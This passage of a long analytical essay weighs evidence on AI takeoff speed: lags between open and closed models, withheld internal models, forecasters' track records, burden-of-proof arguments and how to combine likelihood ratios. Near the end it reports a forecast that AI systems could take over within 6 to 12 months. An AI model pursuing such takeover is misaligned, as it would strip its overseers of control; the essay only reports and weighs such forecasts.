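The shorter figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a delay of 4 to 6 months on those with public data, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar work.

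There are also signs that open models are catching up, though the evidence is mixed. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for earlier open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in under a year. But METR's November update put the doubling time for leading models at 3.6 months, and at that rate open models are not catching up.

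On general ability, the followers were about three months behind the leaders both in late 2025 and in December 2026, while Anthropic's progress became roughly twice as fast. If the leaders double their pace and the followers stay three months behind, the followers must have doubled their pace too. An economy-wide takeoff would look like this, which favours Hanson.

A delay that grew from three months to a year would favour Yudkowsky's conclusion, though not necessarily his reasons. The cause could be chip shortages, a decision by companies to stop releasing weights, or a ban on open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in 2026 and declined to impose it. None of these causes would mean that good ideas had become hard to transfer.

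Open models also provide little evidence about the gap between the leading project and the second. The evidence for a local takeoff is even weaker on that gap, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new frontier models within nine days in November 2026.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these comparisons start from the day a company releases a model, but Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, including one known only as Model 2. In his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8%. He suggests that Anthropic may be keeping Model 2 private because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release,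 or likely to speed up competitors.

When the leading company keeps a model private, it hides part of its advantage. It can also increase that advantage by using the model for research that rivals must do with weaker tools. Companies can run such models on a much larger scale than customers can, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users have.

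Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has no reason to hide improvements that its rivals could not use, so Anthropic evidently thinks its improvements transfer well, which supports Hanson on that point. Anthropic is also keeping them secret, as Kokotajlo expected.

His prediction that the leaders would go quiet is *mixed* at both dates, but it fits 2026 better than 2025. The companies now withhold some of their best models and much of their research, but they still release very strong models for sale to the public every few months because they need the revenue. Competitors can study each release.

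METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast a lead could grow. If one company progressed for a year at 1.9 times the old pace (the estimate for Anthropic) and its nearest rival at 1.4 times (the estimate with other companies' models included), the gap would grow by half a year of progress at the old pace. The rival would need about four months to make that up, which is close to the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, but his figure applies to a world changing 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. And if Anthropic was only catching up with other companies, its faster progress was not widening a lead.

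The claim that one company could gain a decisive advantage is *not yet tested* at either date. The public data favour Hanson's side of the dispute, but this is less certain than a year ago because the delay between private models could be growing even if the delay between public releases is steady. If the leaders began holding each model back for two extra months, a measured delay of three months would mean a real delay of five. Outsiders could check this if every leading company published the date its staff first used each new model.

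## How much weight such arguments deserve

The debate of 2017 to 2019 involved several kinds of reasoning, and their track records can now be roughly compared, although every sample is small.

| Kind of reasoning | What counts as success | Record so far | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism without a magnitude | The effect appears, and opponents expected otherwise | Often right about direction, no help with speed | About a dozen claims, many of them related |
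| Economic regularity | A pattern from other industries recurs in AI | Held for harder ideas and for bottlenecks | Two patterns, with data from many industries |
| Extrapolated trend | Later values fall near the line | Too fast for compute after 2018, too slow for task length after 2024 | Many series, mostly from the same few companies |
| Historical base rate | AI jumps about as often as other technologies | No ten-year jump on general measures | One technology |
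| Expert opinion | Events with a forecast of 20% happen a fifth of the time | Too slow on benchmarks and mathematics | A few surveys and tournaments |

Drexler was right that companies would automate AI research task by task, and Chollet was right that speeding up one part would expose constraints elsewhere. But neither estimated the size of these effects, so a reader in 2019 who accepted both accounts could not have worked out which would be larger. The prediction that "AI will speed up AI research" is also easy to confirm, because it would be true whether AI made research 5% faster or five times as fast.

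The economists had a better starting point, because Bloom and his coauthors had measured falling research productivity in chips, farming and medicine. The same pattern was found in AI, which was a real success for the economists' argument. But people did the research in all of those industries, so studying even a hundred more would teach us little about what happens when machines do it.

Trends are easy to check, and they can predict too much growth or too little. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model in which world population kept growing hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion. Task length, by contrast, grew faster than METR's early trend predicted.

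Base rates depend heavily on which developments we compare AI with. Among ordinary technologies, very large jumps are uncommon. If AI belongs with farming and industry, as Hanson thought, the comparison suggests a huge acceleration, but it rests on only two earlier cases.

### What researchers expected

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the intelligence explosion argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The argument, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 9% of the 299 respondents called it "quite likely"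 and 20% "likely", a total of 29%, which is the same share as in the survey Chollet cited in 2017.

Other respondents answered a related question about what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty.

These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, but the expected date for such machines moved from 2061 to 2060 in the first six years, then to 2047 in a single year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents may have reasoned, sensibly, that better chatbots are not a test of what happens after full automation, or they may have picked "about even" because they had no idea.

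There are good reasons to suspect that the second explanation is correct. Respondents who estimated the probability of such machines by given years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who named the years for given probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17. The 50% date was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks, but 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Respondents also thought that halving researcher effort over the past decade would have slowed AI less than halving the fall in computing costs. That is hard to reconcile with giving even odds to an argument about research effort, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

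The researchers badly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a December 2024 survey gave a median of about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). By October, according to Todd,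 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, four of them about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

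| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all scored questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the program.

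Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in another of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on hard programming problems by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% that September. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one.

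Company leaders did better, in Todd's view. Assuming that what they predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have worked well. He also estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Such comparisons can depend on which version of the forecast is used. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the project's model of the scenario implied, but 0.66 times as fast as in its original graph, which contained an error.

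Not every AI forecast has been too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias, because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated compute and the number of publications. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also discusses some overshooting, and concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores but gives much less reason to raise forecasts of economic change.

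### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad argues that the case for an explosion fails before anyone needs to make a forecast. His target is the "singularity hypothesis", on which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The hypothesis requires growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.
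2. This is an extraordinary claim, so it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
3. There are specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold everything back, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.
4. The main philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome these problems.
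5. People should therefore give the hypothesis little credence.

For step 1, Thorstad points to a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and then becomes infinite. Chalmers had argued that better designers build proportionately better machines, because a small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of redesign. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small.

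This is a good criticism of Chalmers. Step 3 is less secure, particularly the claim about computing power. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR has since published one, the time horizon. This only partly meets his challenge, because nobody has shown that a model with twice the horizon is twice as good at designing its successor.

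Steps 2 and 3 also overlap. Sustained acceleration is rare partly because ideas run out and bottlenecks appear. Someone who starts with a low probability because such acceleration is rare, and then lowers it further for each item in step 3, counts the same history twice.

Tom Davidson and a co-author reply in *Rebooting the singularity* that the hypothesis has weak and strong versions, and that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad leaves room for this, saying that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In an introduction to Naam's article, the blogger Noah Smith doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he thinks AI in 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion.

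A claim of a few years of advances within months therefore needs much less evidence than Bostrom's curve does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives Bostrom's curve a 1% chance and the weaker claim 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 for each would raise Bostrom's curve to about 3% and the weaker claim to 43%.

In a discussion of the reply, a commenter questioned more specifically whether a thousand copies of one AI are worth a thousand researchers. The commenter thought that a company staffed by copies of a single engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots. Davidson's co-author answered that the copies could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. Both effects are plausible, and copies may be the better choice for the first hundred positions but a poor one for the millionth.

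### Whether past mistakes should count

Readers who cannot settle an argument on its merits often look at the record of the person making it. This led to a dispute about Yudkowsky in 2022, when a critic argued that he had made a dramatic and overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. As a young man, for instance, he thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The critic concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers, but admitted choosing the examples that came to mind most easily.

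A defender replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim. On this view, deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and exact probabilities matter less. The critic answered that people already take AI risk seriously, so they now need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 99%.

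The critic is right about probabilities, but neither side's point matters much to an argument whose steps a reader can check. Yudkowsky's reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is correct whatever he once believed about nanotechnology. An author's track record matters when a step rests on the author's judgment, especially if the earlier mistake was about the same subject. For example, Yudkowsky underestimated the importance of computing power, which is a reason to distrust his guess that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold.

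Short-term forecasts have not identified a more reliable group either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. The test was weak because the most and least accurate groups differed very little.

### How to combine verdicts

Likelihood ratios for the verdicts can be multiplied together only if each new ratio takes the earlier evidence into account.

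Two verdicts favour Hanson over Yudkowsky: leading AI needs a great deal of computing power, and small groups do not build it. Both rest largely on the growth of compute. Suppose Hanson's supporters would have given that growth a 60% chance and Yudkowsky's supporters 20%, and that the growth settles both questions. Each verdict alone then favours Hanson by 3 to 1. A reader who starts at even odds and multiplies the two ratios gets 9 to 1, or 90% for Hanson. But this counts the same evidence twice, so the correct figure is 3 to 1, or 75%.

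Verdicts usually overlap only in part. Suppose Hanson's supporters, knowing how much compute AI needs, would give a 90% chance that small groups fall behind, and Yudkowsky's supporters would give 75%. The second ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2. Multiplying it by the first ratio, 3, gives a combined ratio of 3.6, which puts the probability of Hanson's view at 78%.

The tournament results show how large the mistake can become. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. But a single development, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of each outcome. If the four outcomes are treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1.

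Several verdicts from 2026 depend on each other in the same way. METR's partly redacted evidence from Anthropic supports both the claim that AI speeds up AI progress and the case against Chollet's claim that brains were never a bottleneck. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, both verdicts weaken.

Untested claims need similar care, because an explosion requires several of them to be true at once. A reader might give a 70% chance to full automation of AI research within some period, 55% to r being above 1 if that happens, and 60% to compute allowing a tenfold speedup if both are true. The chance of all three is then 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.60, or about 23%. The last two figures must assume that the earlier conditions hold. AI that can do all of a researcher's work would probably also be good at saving compute, so a reader who judged the compute bottleneck by today's AI would set the third figure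 too low.

### When a small difference decides the outcome

Even when everyone agrees on a mechanism, the result can remain uncertain. In the earlier worked example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and β is 1. If r is 1.1, the first two doublings take 8.7 months. If r is 0.9, they take 9.3 months, less than three weeks longer. Twenty doublings, however, take about four years with the higher value and almost sixteen with the lower. By then, progress is four times as fast as at the start if r is 1.1, and a quarter as fast if r is 0.9.

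No company measures its progress precisely enough to notice a difference of three weeks, let alone to attribute it to r. Published estimates of r have credible intervals far wider than the gap between 0.9 and 1.1. A researcher could therefore describe the feedback loop correctly and still not know whether it speeds up or dies away.

Ord's condition for infinite growth in a finite time is just as sensitive to small differences. The times taken by successive generations must add up to a finite total, while the improvements add up without limit. Suppose the first generation takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first ten take 2.9 years, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n<sup>1.1</sup> years, the first ten take 2.7 years, and all the generations together take less than eleven. It would therefore be hard to tell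 the two cases apart with data from only ten generations.

This helps explain why better measurements have not ended the debate. When METR (2025) ran a pilot study of expert disagreements with the Forecasting Research Institute, it noted that people were getting better at measuring AI's research ability but still disagreed about what the results implied. Some expected an economic transformation, and others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

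### Changes of mind in 2026

Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to revise their forecasts in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason.

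According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The forecast is startling from the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, but it doesn't contradict his 2018 argument, which already implied that weaker AI would help speed up progress.

These changes are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of famous names, because people were reacting to the same METR report and the same mathematical results. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because its answers are easy to check.

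The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. He presumably means a more complete loop than today's, since companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

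The two figures have the same deadline but describe different events. If an explosion requires Clark's loop, one person could accept both figures by giving the loop a one-in-three chance of leading to an explosion by the deadline. The other two thirds would include cases where r is below 1, compute runs short, or the loop begins so late in 2028 that it has only a few weeks to work.
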